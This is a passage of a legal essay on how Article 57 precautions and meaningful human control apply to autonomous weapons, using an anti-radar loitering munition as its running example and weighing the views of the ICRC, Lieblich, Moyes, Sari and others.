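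Activation endangers everything in the area that might match the profile, because the munition immediately starts comparing signals with its library. Identification narrows the danger to one emitter, and selection makes the strike imminent. The school beside the radar was arguably in danger from 08:00, although nobody could have identified it then as the place at risk.

The choice of starting point makes little difference to the preparations, because Article 57 also binds planners, whose work comes before the attack. Even on the latest starting point, the crew may not launch at 08:00 and leave every legal question until 09:40. The choice does affect whether the forecast is enough. If the law requires a further check at 09:38 and no person can make it, the crew may use the munition only if the munition can make the check itself. A later starting point could therefore lead to a more permissive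 rule than the ICRC's or a stricter one, depending on whether a machine may do the checking.

A weapon may begin its search some time after activation. If the munition needed half an hour to fly to its area and started looking for radars only on arrival, it would not endanger anything there until 08:30. Boulanin and colleagues note this as a possible exception to treating activation as the start of the attack. With a data link, the supervising person could use the half hour to check the area again. The ICRC defines activation as the point after which the weapon needs no further human action to select and engage targets, so under its definition the judgment would still have to be made at 08:00.

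### The comparison with laying mines

The ICRC cites the rules on landmines to support its choice of activation as the moment for judgment. Amended Protocol II, the 1996 version of the mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, contains several rules that resemble those on attacks but apply when the weapons are emplaced. Article 3(8) bans indiscriminate use, defined as any "placement" of these weapons that meets certain conditions. Article 3(11) requires advance warning of any emplacement that may affect civilians. Soldiers therefore have to consider, before they leave the minefield, who might later enter it.

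Boulanin and colleagues take the placement of a mine to show that an attack can instead be dated from the human act that starts it. For an autonomous weapon, they think the closest equivalent is probably activation. They also note that the drafters copied much of Article 3(8) from Additional Protocol I but changed "indiscriminate attacks" to "indiscriminate use". This could mean that the drafters thought using a mine was equivalent to attacking with it, or equally that they avoided calling placement an attack and wrote a special rule because the general one did not clearly apply.

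The analogy is good evidence that states can attach legal duties to the last human act before a delayed strike, and have done so when nobody would be present later. It is weaker evidence that the general law on attacks already works this way. The ICRC's other reason is that treating activation as the start of the attack fits its requirement that people complete their assessments by then, but this will persuade only readers who already accept that requirement.

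The history of mines is also a reason for caution about relying on a judgment made when mines are laid. Amended Protocol II added requirements for fences, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay active. A year later, most states decided that such measures were inadequate for anti-personnel mines, which their victims set off, and agreed to ban them. The ICRC uses this history to support its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

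### How many attacks one activation contains

A single activation can lead to many strikes, and lawyers disagree about whether these make up one attack. Kwik's *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024) explains that this matters because lawyers often say commanders must make their legal determinations for each attack. If every shot is an attack, a commander has to judge every shot, which rules out weapons that select their own targets. If everything after an activation is one attack, a single judgment can cover a great deal of autonomous activity. Kwik rejects both readings and groups strikes into attacks by how close they are in time and space.

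The Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* (2024), a summary of Kwik's work, shows how the number of attacks depends on what counts as one. At 12:00 a commander activates a weapon against a tank platoon, and it fires seven shots at four tanks. At 15:00 the same weapon fires six shots at four tanks guarding a city's main routes. There are 13 attacks if each shot counts as one, eight if each target does, and two if each activation does. Kwik's method gives five, presumably because the platoon was together while the other four tanks stood on separate roads. Under his method, how strikes are grouped affects how often the commander must verify targets and consider canceling, and which strikes may share one proportionality assessment.

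The ICRC counts each occasion on which the weapon selects and engages a particular person or object as a separate attack, even if it fires several times at once. All these attacks begin at activation. The munition in the example has one warhead, so it can carry out at most one attack, but the judgment at 08:00 has to cover every attack it might carry out. If the crew launched six munitions together, there could be six attacks, all beginning at 08:00. By then the supervising person would have to be satisfied about each possible strike, including the possibility that two of them land close together.

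If no radar switches on before 10:30, no strike takes place and, in the ICRC's view, there was no attack. Whether an attack began at 08:00 therefore becomes clear only afterwards. The supervising person has to carry out their duties before this is known, so in practice those duties apply to the decision to activate the weapon, whether or not a strike follows.

The end of an attack matters too, because a new attack requires a new assessment. According to Boulanin and colleagues, an attack could end when someone deactivates the weapon, or when the weapon destroys itself, uses up its munitions or stops searching. If the crew sends the munition a second radar type to search for at 09:00, that may be a new attack, and the supervising person would have to assess the whole remaining search again. If the crew only pauses the search and then resumes it, the earlier assessment may still be valid.

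### Whether a long attack empties the duty

If an attack begins when the weapon is activated, a single attack can last for hours and cover a large area. Taken far enough, this reading would leave commanders with little duty to judge. A commander could treat a month of patrols over a province as one attack, assess it once, and weigh the total expected civilian harm against the total expected military gain. To verify targets, the commander would only have to approve a type of target. A strike beside a clinic could then seem acceptable because five other strikes destroyed radars in empty fields.

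The ICRC answers that each strike is a separate attack and must be lawful by itself, so attackers must weigh the harm at the clinic against the advantage of destroying the radar beside it. Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom and several other states maintain that attackers may assess the advantage from an attack "as a whole". The ICRC replies that even such an attack must be a finite event with defined limits, and that its strikes must be connected, for example because they are intended to destroy one composite objective.

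In its example, a force launches loitering weapons against radars as part of a coordinated assault on an air-defense system, and may value each strike by what it contributes to that assault. Destroying a radar is then worth more if doing so opens a route for aircraft than if the radar is isolated. The supervising person must still assess each strike separately. Additional Protocol I also forbids attackers to bombard clearly separate objectives in a town as though they were one. Boulanin and colleagues consider it unsettled how far this rule restricts a weapon programmed to seek several targets on one mission.

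Counting strikes separately prevents a commander from hiding a bad strike among good ones, but it doesn't make the judgment more recent. Each of the six attacks is still based on what the supervising person knew at 08:00. Boulanin and colleagues found that states had not yet taken detailed positions on how old an assessment may be. Most seemed to think that it depends on the surroundings, and that a changeable or populated area calls for a judgment closer in time to the strike. In summarizing the 2020 discussions, the GGE's chair said that human judgment needed to be "reasonably temporally proximate" to an attack to remain valid.

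The ICRC therefore needs its limits on duration and area as well as its way of counting. A 2.5-hour search of empty country for a distinctive military radar could pass its test, but a 24-hour patrol over a district with a busy road probably could not, because the lawfulness of many possible strikes would depend on traffic that nobody could predict at launch.

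## The view that a person must judge each attack as it happens

In the ICRC's view, the supervising person in the example completes the judgment at 08:00. The munition may then strike at 09:40 without anyone having considered that radar or the people near it. Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, argue that using a weapon this way is unlawful, however careful the earlier judgment was, because a person must exercise discretion over each attack while it is happening.

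Some people judge autonomous weapons by results and see no reason to ban a weapon that would spare more civilians than human soldiers do. Others object to machines deciding to kill, whatever the results. Lieblich (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, a presentation to a UN meeting in Geneva, found neither side convincing and tried to get past the stalled debate. Supporters can always answer criticism of the results with an optimistic forecast about technology, while opponents on principle have to accept more deaths to keep machines out of the decision.

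### The comparison with administrative law

Administrative law governs how officials use power over individuals, for example when they grant licenses or refuse benefits. An official with discretion must consider each decision in light of the power's purpose and the interests of the people affected. Officials therefore may not "fetter" their discretion, that is, bind themselves in advance to an answer that no new fact could change.

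Lieblich gives two reasons for this rule. The first is that respecting people requires an official to consider each person's case before acting against them. The second is that nobody can foresee every situation, so officials who cannot adjust will make worse decisions in the long run, even if a fixed rule sometimes gives a good result.

Lawyers did not traditionally apply such ideas to war. The Lieber Code, the Union army's instructions of 1863, treated enemy citizens as part of the enemy. Lieblich thinks this made more sense when most wars were between states of similar strength. Today an advanced military often fights an armed group in a place where no government can protect the civilians. The attacker then has power over them that resembles a government's, and Lieblich thinks the attacker takes on some of a government's duties, even without controlling the territory.

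Lieblich bases these duties on the "constant care" that Article 57(1) requires, which he reads as a duty to exercise discretion during planning and throughout the attack, "up to the last moment before pulling the trigger". With an autonomous weapon, only the machine could exercise discretion at that last moment. He argues that it can't, because it follows preset algorithms and lacks metacognition, the ability to reflect on its own reasoning. On this view, the person who launches the weapon has already made the decision. If a family takes shelter beside the radar at 09:00, nobody decides whether the attack should still go ahead, and at most an earlier estimate allowed for the chance that civilians would be there.

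The point about metacognition is weaker than it was in 2016 because some AI models can now check and revise their own reasoning, but it still applies to a munition that compares signals with a library.

Lieblich cites *British Oxygen v. Minister of Technology*, in which a company that had bought thousands of gas cylinders challenged a British ministry's refusal to give investment grants for items costing less than £25. The House of Lords let the ministry keep its rule, provided it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. Officials may therefore decide by general rules made in advance if somebody remains available to consider an exception. A target profile could be such a rule, but without a data link, nobody is available to make an exception. This comparison supports requiring a person who can stop a strike more strongly than it supports requiring a fresh decision on every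 strike.

Lieblich acknowledges that IHL does not refer directly to administrative law. He uses the comparison to interpret "constant care" and the human rights ban on arbitrary killing.

### Why programming and launching are not enough for Lieblich

Schmitt and Thurnher answer that people do exercise discretion, but earlier, when they program the weapon and decide to launch it. Lieblich replies that this is too early. Programmers know nothing about the particular attack. Commanders know more, but he argues that if they can predict exactly what the weapon will do, it is too simple to meet the complex standards of IHL, and if they cannot, launching it is not an exercise of discretion over the result.

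This dilemma is less convincing for narrow uses. An anti-radar munition is simple and fairly predictable, and it doesn't have to assess the risk to civilians itself if planners have chosen an area with no civilians. Lieblich's argument is stronger for a weapon sent into a town, where it would have to respond to situations its commander could not list in advance.

A designer could also program the weapon to hold its fire whenever a situation is too complex. Lieblich objects that recognizing complexity already takes discretion. It does when a crowd's behavior is hard to interpret, but some warning signs are easy to define, such as a weak signal match or two emitters close together. A weapon that held its fire when it detected these signs would avoid some mistakes, though it would miss any complication its sensors cannot detect.

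Fixing decisions in advance also affects whose priorities prevail. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a civil society bulletin on the UN discussions, records a warning from another speaker, Kalmanovitz, that militarily advanced countries may program in a preference for shifting risk from their own forces to civilians. Greater civilian harm would then be treated as proportionate. A soldier at the scene may share that preference, but the program would apply it in every attack.

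### Moyes on individual attacks

Richard Moyes reaches a similar conclusion without relying on administrative law. He works for Article 36, a British organization that is named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews and that coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". His argument appears in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a report on an expert meeting in Switzerland. He starts from two premises that he expects most people to accept. The first is that a machine should not apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, is not really in control.

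The legal argument depends on the word "attack". IHL binds people, and it requires them to judge each attack by its specific military objective and the circumstances at the time. Moyes concludes that a person must make a legal judgment about that objective at that time and be able to act on that judgment. A machine may not go on from one attack to the next without a new human judgment, or choose its own military objective. Better technology would not change this, because IHL would still bind people rather than the machine.

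In Moyes's view, one attack can include several strikes on several objects, provided it has limits in time, space and purpose, so a person need not approve every shot. If a commander knows that a group of fighting vehicles is in a bounded area, a weapon might reasonably strike them one by one under a single judgment. As the area grows, the commander knows less about it, and at some point the judgment is no longer reasonable. Moyes says existing law does not specify where that point is, and he wants states to agree on it.

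Moyes lets related strikes share a judgment but requires a new one when the weapon moves on. He worries that autonomy will otherwise stretch the meaning of "attack" until one judgment covers a whole campaign. The ICRC avoids this by counting each strike as a separate attack, but it lets a person judge them all when the weapon is activated. In the example from Kwik's work, Moyes would probably accept one judgment for the tank platoon at 12:00 but not let it cover the four tanks on the city's main routes at 15:00.

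A Geneva Academy briefing calls for limiting the duration and area of every attack, so that people can recognize changed circumstances and adjust in time.

How Moyes's test applies to the anti-radar munition depends on what the commander knows at 08:00. If reports place one air-defense battery in a particular valley, its radars could be a specific objective even though nobody knows which will switch on. If the crew is sending the munition across 20 square kilometers to find out whether any radar is there, the commander has approved only a type of target. Moyes also expects a clear ability to intervene in a weapon that operates for a long time, because information about its surroundings goes out of date. He gives no number of hours, so he might accept judgment at activation for a short, well-defined attack, though Lieblich and Benvenisti would not.

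### A human rights argument about timing

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) also argue for requiring human control during the attack, even if the weapon obeys IHL better than soldiers do. They define meaningful human control as an operator's ability to intervene in the targeting decision at some point during the engagement. Programming the weapon and deciding to deploy it don't count because both happen too early.

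Shany and Shereshevsky argue that IHL permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never obliges them to. While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell once chose not to shoot a half-dressed enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. The law would have allowed the shot, and an autonomous weapon would have fired. A force equipped with such weapons might attack every lawful target it found. Shany and Shereshevsky value the choice itself, whether the soldier acts from pity or on a whim. They link it to the human dignity of both the soldier, who can still refuse to attack, and the target, who can still hope to be spared.

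Shany and Shereshevsky find no explicit rule in IHL that protects this choice, and only some support in its general principle of humanity. They find more support in human rights law. In its General Comment 36 on the right to life, the UN Human Rights Committee, of which Shany was then a member, said that states should not develop or operate autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgment unless it has been established that their use conforms with that right. IHL normally takes priority in war because it is the more specific law, but Shany and Shereshevsky argue that human rights law can be more specific here because IHL does not deal with this aspect of dignity.

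They present this as a possible reading, not settled law. They acknowledge that the Committee raised difficult questions without definitively answering them, that human rights law has almost never governed targeting decisions in combat, and that states may not accept the argument. They also say a large enough reduction in harm could outweigh the loss of human choice. A state could therefore try to justify a particular autonomous weapon, most naturally during its legal review, by showing that it would greatly improve compliance.

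The argument is most persuasive for weapons that attack people at close range. An operator reviewing a radar signal would probably not see the crew and so have no particular reason to spare them. Shany and Shereshevsky would still count the operator's formal power to refuse, even if the operator usually defers to a computer. Moyes thinks a formal power isn't enough if the person doesn't understand what they are approving.

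### Soldiers also follow earlier decisions

A soldier who fires on an order is also carrying out a decision that somebody else made earlier. Bassok (2020), in *The Soldier as an Autonomous Weapon*, argues that Lieblich and Benvenisti misunderstand orders. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, he says that the point of an order is to relieve soldiers of weighing the case themselves. They have to disobey only manifestly unlawful orders, which they can recognize without the kind of deliberation that administrative law expects of officials.

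Lieblich and Benvenisti can reply that soldiers keep the ability to react. Suppose a gun crew has orders to destroy a radar and sees a school bus stop beside it. The crew can hold its fire and report back, and the duty to cancel an attack can apply to the crew. Bassok still sees a difference between soldiers and machines, but he attributes it to emotion, since a soldier may refuse an order out of revulsion even when lawyers have cleared it.

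The objection weakens the claim that the law demands full discretion before every shot, because many soldiers fire at targets they cannot see and rely on the officer who chose the coordinates. It does not refute the more modest claim that someone in the chain of command should be able to notice an unexpected fact and stop the attack.

### Mines, missiles and missile defense

If fixing a decision in advance is unlawful, many weapons already in service may be unlawful too. Even a bullet cannot be recalled once fired, and *Bombs Bots and the Principle of Distinction* counts anti-radiation missiles, certain anti-armor weapons, automatic point defenses and many loitering munitions as autonomous.

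Lieblich answers that with bullets, ballistic rockets and artillery shells, the time between decision and impact is too short for circumstances to change in a way that calls for a new decision. This reply does not cover the long-range cruise missile discussed earlier. He could add that a person at least considered the missile's particular target, but his objection to autonomous weapons would then rest more on who chose the target than on the delay.

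Lieblich largely accepts that his argument also counts against mines. He suggests that they may be indiscriminate because they fix the decision to attack in advance. He also expects commanders to use mines cautiously because they know mines are crude, whereas a weapon that seems intelligent may tempt them to leave the judgment to it. States have not gone that far, and the law still permits anti-vehicle mines under restrictions.

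Missile defense is a harder case for this view, because it protects people and often works too fast for anyone to approve each shot. At the ICRC meeting, one speaker described C-RAM, a system that shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds aimed at military bases. A commander activates it, oversees it and can switch it off. Its computer sets the zones where it may fire using constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft. Rounds that miss destroy themselves. The speaker knew of no reported incident of collateral damage in the previous 11 years. Participants asked whether operators had time to intervene and were told that the system ran only for limited periods.

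Lieblich's conclusion allows for such systems, because he requires a human decision "when human lives are affected" and a rocket has no one aboard. But this exception holds only if the system can reliably tell rockets from aircraft. Another speaker at the meeting reported that Iron Dome, an Israeli system that intercepts rockets, had sometimes misidentified friendly aircraft as possible threats. Under Moyes's approach, a commander could treat the defense of one base against one barrage as a single attack, with clear limits in time and place.

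### What Article 57 says about planners

Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so planning must have some legal relevance. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that people decide what type of weapon to launch, on what mission and in what circumstances. He considers that decision, and the planning behind it, essential to constraining the use of force and meeting legal requirements.

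Lieblich agrees that planners must exercise discretion but denies that this is sufficient. The duties of constant care and cancellation are good evidence that the drafters expected judgment to continue after planning, but weaker evidence that a person must follow every attack to its end. The duty to cancel applies when a problem "becomes apparent", and the treaty article does not explicitly require that someone always be in a position to see it. "Constant care" is too general to settle the matter alone.

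The text therefore supports a continuing duty better than it supports human approval of each attack. Shany and Shereshevsky would prefer states to write new IHL rules requiring meaningful human control, partly because stretching general principles could also help states that want to expand what military necessity allows.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) object to using one formula for every weapon and use. They call the Dutch approach, which locates human control in the planning stage, "overly permissive", and they think other formulas are too restrictive. A rule could instead treat proportionality differently depending on the mission. Planners of a deliberate mission can study the surroundings of a known target, and if the weapon flies straight there, their assessment may still be valid when it arrives. If the weapon loiters, they don't know where or when it will strike, so the case for another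 human assessment before it attacks is stronger.

### Which weapons the view would forbid

None of these writers lists forbidden weapons. The table shows what their arguments imply for several uses, assuming each otherwise complies with IHL.

| Use | Lieblich and Benvenisti | Moyes | Shany and Shereshevsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-radar munition with no data link | Forbidden | Permitted only for a short attack on a specific, known objective | Forbidden unless it greatly improves compliance |
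| Same munition, with an operator who must approve the strike | Permitted | Permitted if the operator understands the situation | Permitted |
| Same munition, with an operator who can only veto the strike | Uncertain | Permitted if the attack is limited and the operator has enough information and time | Permitted |
| Supervised defense against rockets | Permitted if no lives are at risk | Permitted within clear limits | Permitted |
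| Weapon that hunts individual soldiers without live control | Forbidden | Forbidden if it moves from one attack to another | Forbidden unless it greatly improves compliance |

The entry on the munition with no data link is less certain if only enemy troops could be harmed. Under the traditional reading of IHL, soldiers are lawful targets because of their status, so the attacker may not need to decide anything about them individually. Lieblich replies that the moral case for attacking soldiers also depends on the threat they pose, and that someone must still recognize when a soldier is wounded or surrendering. He cites scholars who argue for a duty to capture soldiers where possible, but acknowledges that this may not yet be law. These arguments apply more strongly to a weapon that targets soldiers than to one that attacks a radar, which remains a military objective even when its crew is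 inside.

With live approval, the munition in the example would have to send the signal match to an operator at 09:40, ideally with an image of the surroundings, and keep circling until the operator answered. If the radar switched off in the meantime, the munition would lose its chance to strike, and if jamming cut the link, it could not strike at all. The attacker would give up much of what makes these weapons attractive. Whether operators supervise well enough under such pressure to justify that loss is a separate, practical question.

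## The view that the duty continues and a machine may complete it

Lieblich and Benvenisti want a person to finish the legal judgment just before each strike, because they consider a judgment made at launch incomplete. Sari agrees that it is incomplete but denies that only a person can finish it. In his view, the duty to verify the target continues after the crew activates the munition at 08:00, and the munition can complete that duty at 09:40 by confirming that the emitter it has found is one of the radars its users decided to attack.

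### Why approving a category is not enough

Article 57 requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked". Sari takes this to mean the actual people or things the attack will hit, not the class they belong to. A commander may know that mobile rocket launchers are military by nature without knowing whether the vehicle in front of a sensor is a launcher or a truck.

National manuals support this reading. The Danish manual extends verification to anything that could reveal more about the individual object, and the US manual tells attackers to confirm that the object is the intended target. Denmark and Norway also state that putting an object on an approved target list does not fulfil the duty.

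International courts have taken a similar approach. In *Strugar*, which concerned the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges looked for credible intelligence that the specific target was military and found none. They did not accept a mere assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. In *Dragomir Milošević*, the appeal judges refused to accept that the character of a zone made attacks there lawful.

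Sari concludes that nobody can finish verifying the target at 08:00, because there is no particular radar to verify yet. The court cases only partly support him. They show that an attacker can't justify hitting an object on the basis of the area around it, but neither case involved a narrow category in which every member was military. They therefore don't settle whether a sound judgment about all the members would cover the one that a weapon strikes.

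### The four components of verification

The treaty doesn't list the steps of verification. Sari derives four from its wording, its drafting history and military practice. Attackers gather information about the object and its surroundings. They assess how reliable that information is, including whether it is current and whether the enemy could have planted it. They decide whether the object is a military objective that the law allows them to attack, which Sari calls legal characterization. Finally, they confirm that the object they are about to hit is the one they characterized, which he calls individuation.

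In an ordinary air strike on an ammunition depot, a drone might photograph the building and analysts might compare the pictures with intercepted radio traffic. A commander, advised by a lawyer, would decide that the depot is a lawful target, and the pilot would check that the building in the bombsight is the one in the file. Each step can go wrong even if the others are done correctly. The pictures may be a month old, or the pilot may mistake the warehouse next door for the depot.

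Different people already carry out these steps at different times, and no single stage of NATO's targeting process completes them all. Sari argues that if people can divide the work among themselves, they can also assign part of it to a machine.

### The Harpy and a system modeled on the SPICE-250

With the Harpy, people complete the legal characterization before launch. They decide that active enemy air-defense radars are military objectives, choose the signatures that represent them, and set how close a match must be. The munition performs the remaining step, matching an emission to a signature in its library.

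Sari considers the machine's role modest. The hostile emission defines the category, so the munition directly applies the users' decision when it finds a match. It also strikes as soon as it confirms the match, so it doesn't have to keep track of which object it selected.

The SPICE-250 bomb normally attacks a target that a person has assigned. Its manufacturer, Rafael, lets the user set the policy on whether the bomb may attack something else if it can't find that target. Sari imagines a more autonomous system based on it, which searches an area for mobile air-defense systems and self-propelled artillery whose positions are unknown. The system classifies the vehicles it detects, ranks those that qualify as targets, and tracks the one it selects until the strike.

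| Component | Harpy | System modeled on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People supply the signatures and the search area; the munition detects emissions | People supply profiles of several target types; the system searches with a camera and detects vehicles |
| Assessing reliability | People set how close a match must be; the munition scores each emission | People set the required confidence; the system scores each vehicle on learned visual features |
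| Legal characterization | People, before launch | People, before launch, unless the system alters its own profiles |
| Individuation | The munition, just before it dives | The system, which must then keep track of the vehicle until impact |

The second case is harder because the learned features are only a proxy for military status. A network trained on photographs may have learned to rely on details that happen to be common in them, such as tracks in mud or a type of background. It could then mistake a construction vehicle on a muddy site for a gun.

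Tracking adds another possible error. If the chosen vehicle drives under a bridge and a similar truck comes out first, the system may follow the truck instead. If the system keeps learning during use, it may change its profiles or its confidence threshold. Sari says this would blur the line between applying a legal characterization that people have made and making a new one.

Both of Sari's cases involve equipment that is military by nature, which makes it easier to say that people finish the legal characterization in advance. They could not finish it in advance for a hotel that is a lawful target only while troops are staying there. A machine sent to attack such hotels would have to recognize each one and also decide its legal status. Even for a radar, part of the characterization depends on a forecast, because a radar that friendly troops had captured would produce the same match.

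### The dilemma for the ICRC

The ICRC holds that only people may determine whether an attack is lawful, and that they must do so by the time the weapon is activated. Sari replies that a person cannot fully verify an object that nobody has yet selected. If a person must nevertheless do all of the verification, no weapon that selects its own targets can be lawful. Lieblich and Benvenisti accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not, since it proposes to ban only some autonomous weapons. If the ICRC instead lets a machine do some of the verification, it must give up its claim that people can never delegate legal assessments.

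Sari also questions the ICRC's distinction between the technical tasks a machine may perform and the legal ones it may not. A munition that checks whether a signal matches its library to a required level of confidence is gathering information and assessing how reliable that information is. Article 57 requires both, so he doesn't see how the ICRC can call the check merely technical.

The ICRC's position paper contains no reply, but one can be reconstructed from its premises. The reply would build on the point, already made in defense of the cruise missile comparison, that choosing a category can settle the status of everything in it. If the commander establishes at 08:00 that only enemy air-defense radars could trigger the munition, the commander has already verified the radar it hits at 09:40. On this view, the signal match triggers the strike, much as a fuze sets off a shell, and adds no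 legal judgment. The munition's accuracy is among the facts the commander must assess beforehand.

This reply works when the target is a distinctive radar, but not for the system modeled on the SPICE-250 if civilian trucks use the same roads as the guns. The commander could say only that the system can usually tell military objects from civilian ones, not that everything capable of triggering it is military. Relying on the system to pick out lawful targets is the kind of delegation Sari describes.

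The ICRC could accept that result, because its proposed limits on targets and places would rule out such a mission anyway. The disagreement therefore matters little for the anti-radar munition, but a great deal for a weapon that searches for and attacks military vehicles among civilian ones. The ICRC would forbid such a weapon however accurate it was, while Sari would allow it if it was accurate enough.

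### Whether Article 57 requires a human mind

Several other lawyers think the treaty allows machines to carry out precautions. Tim McFarland, whom Sari quotes, finds no explicit requirement that a person rather than software complete any step in targeting. Boothby (2025), in *AI Warfare and the Law*, calls Article 57(2) "agnostic" about whether a human or another entity performs the precautions, because its wording is passive. The paragraph begins by stating that precautions "shall be taken", without specifying by whom, but its clauses on verification and proportionality name "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Boothby's grammatical point is therefore more persuasive for the duty to cancel.

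Sari accepts that the duty belongs to people but says this does not determine which instruments they may use to fulfill it. He adds that the French text, unlike the English and Spanish, uses a phrase that is not limited to natural persons. This is weak evidence because the other two versions are equally authentic and the drafters were writing in the 1970s.

Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that the treaty article on precautions requires attackers to complete an analysis but doesn't require human judgment. He expects that machines may one day do this analysis as well as people or better. He also notes that states disagree about whether the law requires human involvement in selecting and engaging targets, and infers that no prohibition currently exists. The disagreement shows that states haven't agreed on a ban, but not that they have accepted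 machine verification under the existing rules.

Lewis (2022) argues that current international law presupposes that its legal agents are human, so people must be able to administer, understand and assess any use of AI in war. Masahiro Kurosaki, quoted by Jensen, agrees that the law has centered on humans but regards this as a product of history that could change. The Harpy might meet Lewis's condition, because its users can understand how it matches signals. The condition would be harder to meet with a system whose users cannot tell which visual features it relies on.

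According to Sari, the Australian military lawyer Damian Copeland objects that terms such as "recognize" and "doubt" clearly imply human cognition. A state may therefore require, as a matter of law, that people perform or directly control the functions that rules with such terms govern. His clearest example is Article 52(3), which presumes civilian status in cases of doubt.

Sari answers that this rule prescribes what must happen when the information is inadequate, but does not specify who must notice that it is. A machine that does not fire when its confidence is below a set threshold treats the object as civilian, as the rule requires. If the threshold is wrong, the fault is in the programming, not in the use of a machine.

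This answers Copeland only if the machine's confidence is a good measure of how likely it is to be right. A classifier can assign high confidence to its identification of an object unlike anything in its training data. A person might hesitate over the same object because something about the scene seemed odd, even if they couldn't quantify their doubt. Copeland's argument is therefore stronger as a warning about how machines fail than as a claim about what the word "doubt" means.

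Sari argues that if a person could feasibly verify the target with greater confidence than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires that person's involvement, other things being equal. If the munition has a camera and a good data link, and the radar is likely to keep transmitting for several minutes, an operator should look at the picture. If the radar is guiding missiles at an aircraft and will switch off within seconds, the attacker could lose the whole advantage by waiting for the operator. Sari would let a machine perform all four components in such a case, provided it can verify targets to the required standard and the military benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm.

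### Whether machines can verify as well as people

If the law permits delegation, the remaining question is how well the machine performs. Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that critics compare machines with an idealized soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly, while real soldiers are tired and frightened and make predictable errors of judgment. He would therefore judge an autonomous weapon by whether it complies with IHL at least as well as human soldiers do.

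Heller also thinks that critics exaggerate how often soldiers must understand what another person intends. Recognizing a uniform only requires recognizing an object. Soldiers who surrender must show that they intend to, but an ICRC commentary lists a few usual signs, such as laying down weapons and raising both hands, and Heller thinks a machine could learn them. The ICRC is less confident in its newer position paper, where it finds no gesture with an agreed meaning.

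Heller accepts that some cases require human understanding. Human Rights Watch described a frightened mother running after two children playing with toy guns near a soldier. If the guns are obviously toys, Heller thinks a machine could recognize them. If they look real and the mother shouts nothing clear, a person is better able to see that the children are playing. He adds that a soldier who can understand the scene may still shoot, for example after 36 hours without sleep.

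The performance figures Heller cites are less useful. One system sorted photographs of consumer goods into 1,000 categories with 94.78% accuracy, and a commercial security scanner recognized certain types of weapon with nearly 95% certainty. Neither figure measures how well a weapon recognizes vehicles under camouflage, in snow, or in other conditions missing from its training data.

A system with a high recognition rate can also select many wrong targets. Suppose an area contains 10 rocket launchers and 990 civilian trucks. A system recognizes 95% of the launchers and mistakes 5% of the trucks for launchers. If it examines every vehicle, it will on average pick out 9.5 launchers and 49.5 trucks, so about 84% of its matches will be wrong. That would fail even Norway's standard, under which a target must be more likely than not to be lawful. For 95% of the matches to be right, the system could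 mistake only about one truck in 2,000 for a launcher.

In an area with 10 launchers and no trucks, the same system would make none of these mistakes. Its test results alone therefore can't establish that its verification is good enough. Someone also has to know what else is in the area, which can change between approval and strike.

In the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024), Copeland suggests that legal reviews test for such differences by examining each targeting function in realistic scenarios with varied terrain, weather and tactical situations. A review might find that a system can identify artillery lawfully in open desert but not near a building site. Australia added this kind of review to its guide and planned to try it out over 12 to 24 months. A commander would learn from the results where a machine's verification is reliable, but would still have to decide whether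 the mission matched the test conditions.

### Why proportionality must also wait

Sari applies the same reasoning to proportionality. Expected civilian harm depends on where the target is and what surrounds it, and military advantage depends on what the target is. If the munition selects its target at 09:40, nobody can finish comparing the two at 08:00. Sari concludes that the proportionality rule applies only after the weapon has selected a specific objective. The duty to minimize civilian harm also cannot be completed before then. If the system ranks its targets, the same is true of the duty to choose, among similar objectives, the one whose attack would endanger civilians least.

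The wording of Article 57 makes this conclusion doubtful. It forbids "deciding to launch" an attack expected to cause excessive harm, and a person decides to launch the munition at 08:00. Boothby places the proportionality duty before the system determines that an object is a military objective. If the rule did not apply until 09:40, a commander could launch into a town without first weighing the expected civilian harm against the military advantage.

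Sari tries to prevent this by insisting that planners remain bound and must arrange for the assessment. A simpler rule would require a forecast at launch and a check once the weapon has found its target. In the earlier example of a village inside the search area, the forecast would show that the villagers were at risk, and the later check would establish whether the radar was in the village.

Sari says planners can provide for the later assessment by bringing a person back in, automating the judgment, or programming the weapon to withdraw when civilians may be at risk.

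Bringing a person back in means that someone who can be held accountable weighs lives against military advantage. The operator needs enough information to do this. With only the location of a radar signal, an operator could find nearby houses on a map but could not tell whether anyone was home. The munition would need a camera, or the operator would need another source, such as a drone. Sari acknowledges that this would almost certainly slow the attack.

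To automate the judgment, programmers have to express it in numbers. In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers write the proportionality rule as a ratio. An attack is lawful if IH/MA ≤ p, where IH is the expected incidental harm, MA is the military advantage, and p is the highest acceptable ratio. If p is 0.25 and the advantage is 10, an attack with an expected harm of 2 passes because its ratio is 0.2, while one with an expected harm of 3 fails because its ratio is 0.3.

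Kwik and colleagues want to show that a programmer could write down the whole legal test, but they do not claim that such a system is feasible. The formula is easy to compute once someone supplies the numbers, but the treaty provides neither a unit of military advantage nor a value for p. The advantage can also change for reasons the munition cannot detect, such as the cancellation of an air raid that the targeted radar threatened.

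Another problem is that their rule for minimizing harm selects the option with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. It would therefore select an attack with a harm of 2 and an advantage of 10 over one with a harm of 1 and an advantage of 4, although the first causes twice the harm. A commander might be able to defend that choice, but the treaty requires the least civilian harm feasible.

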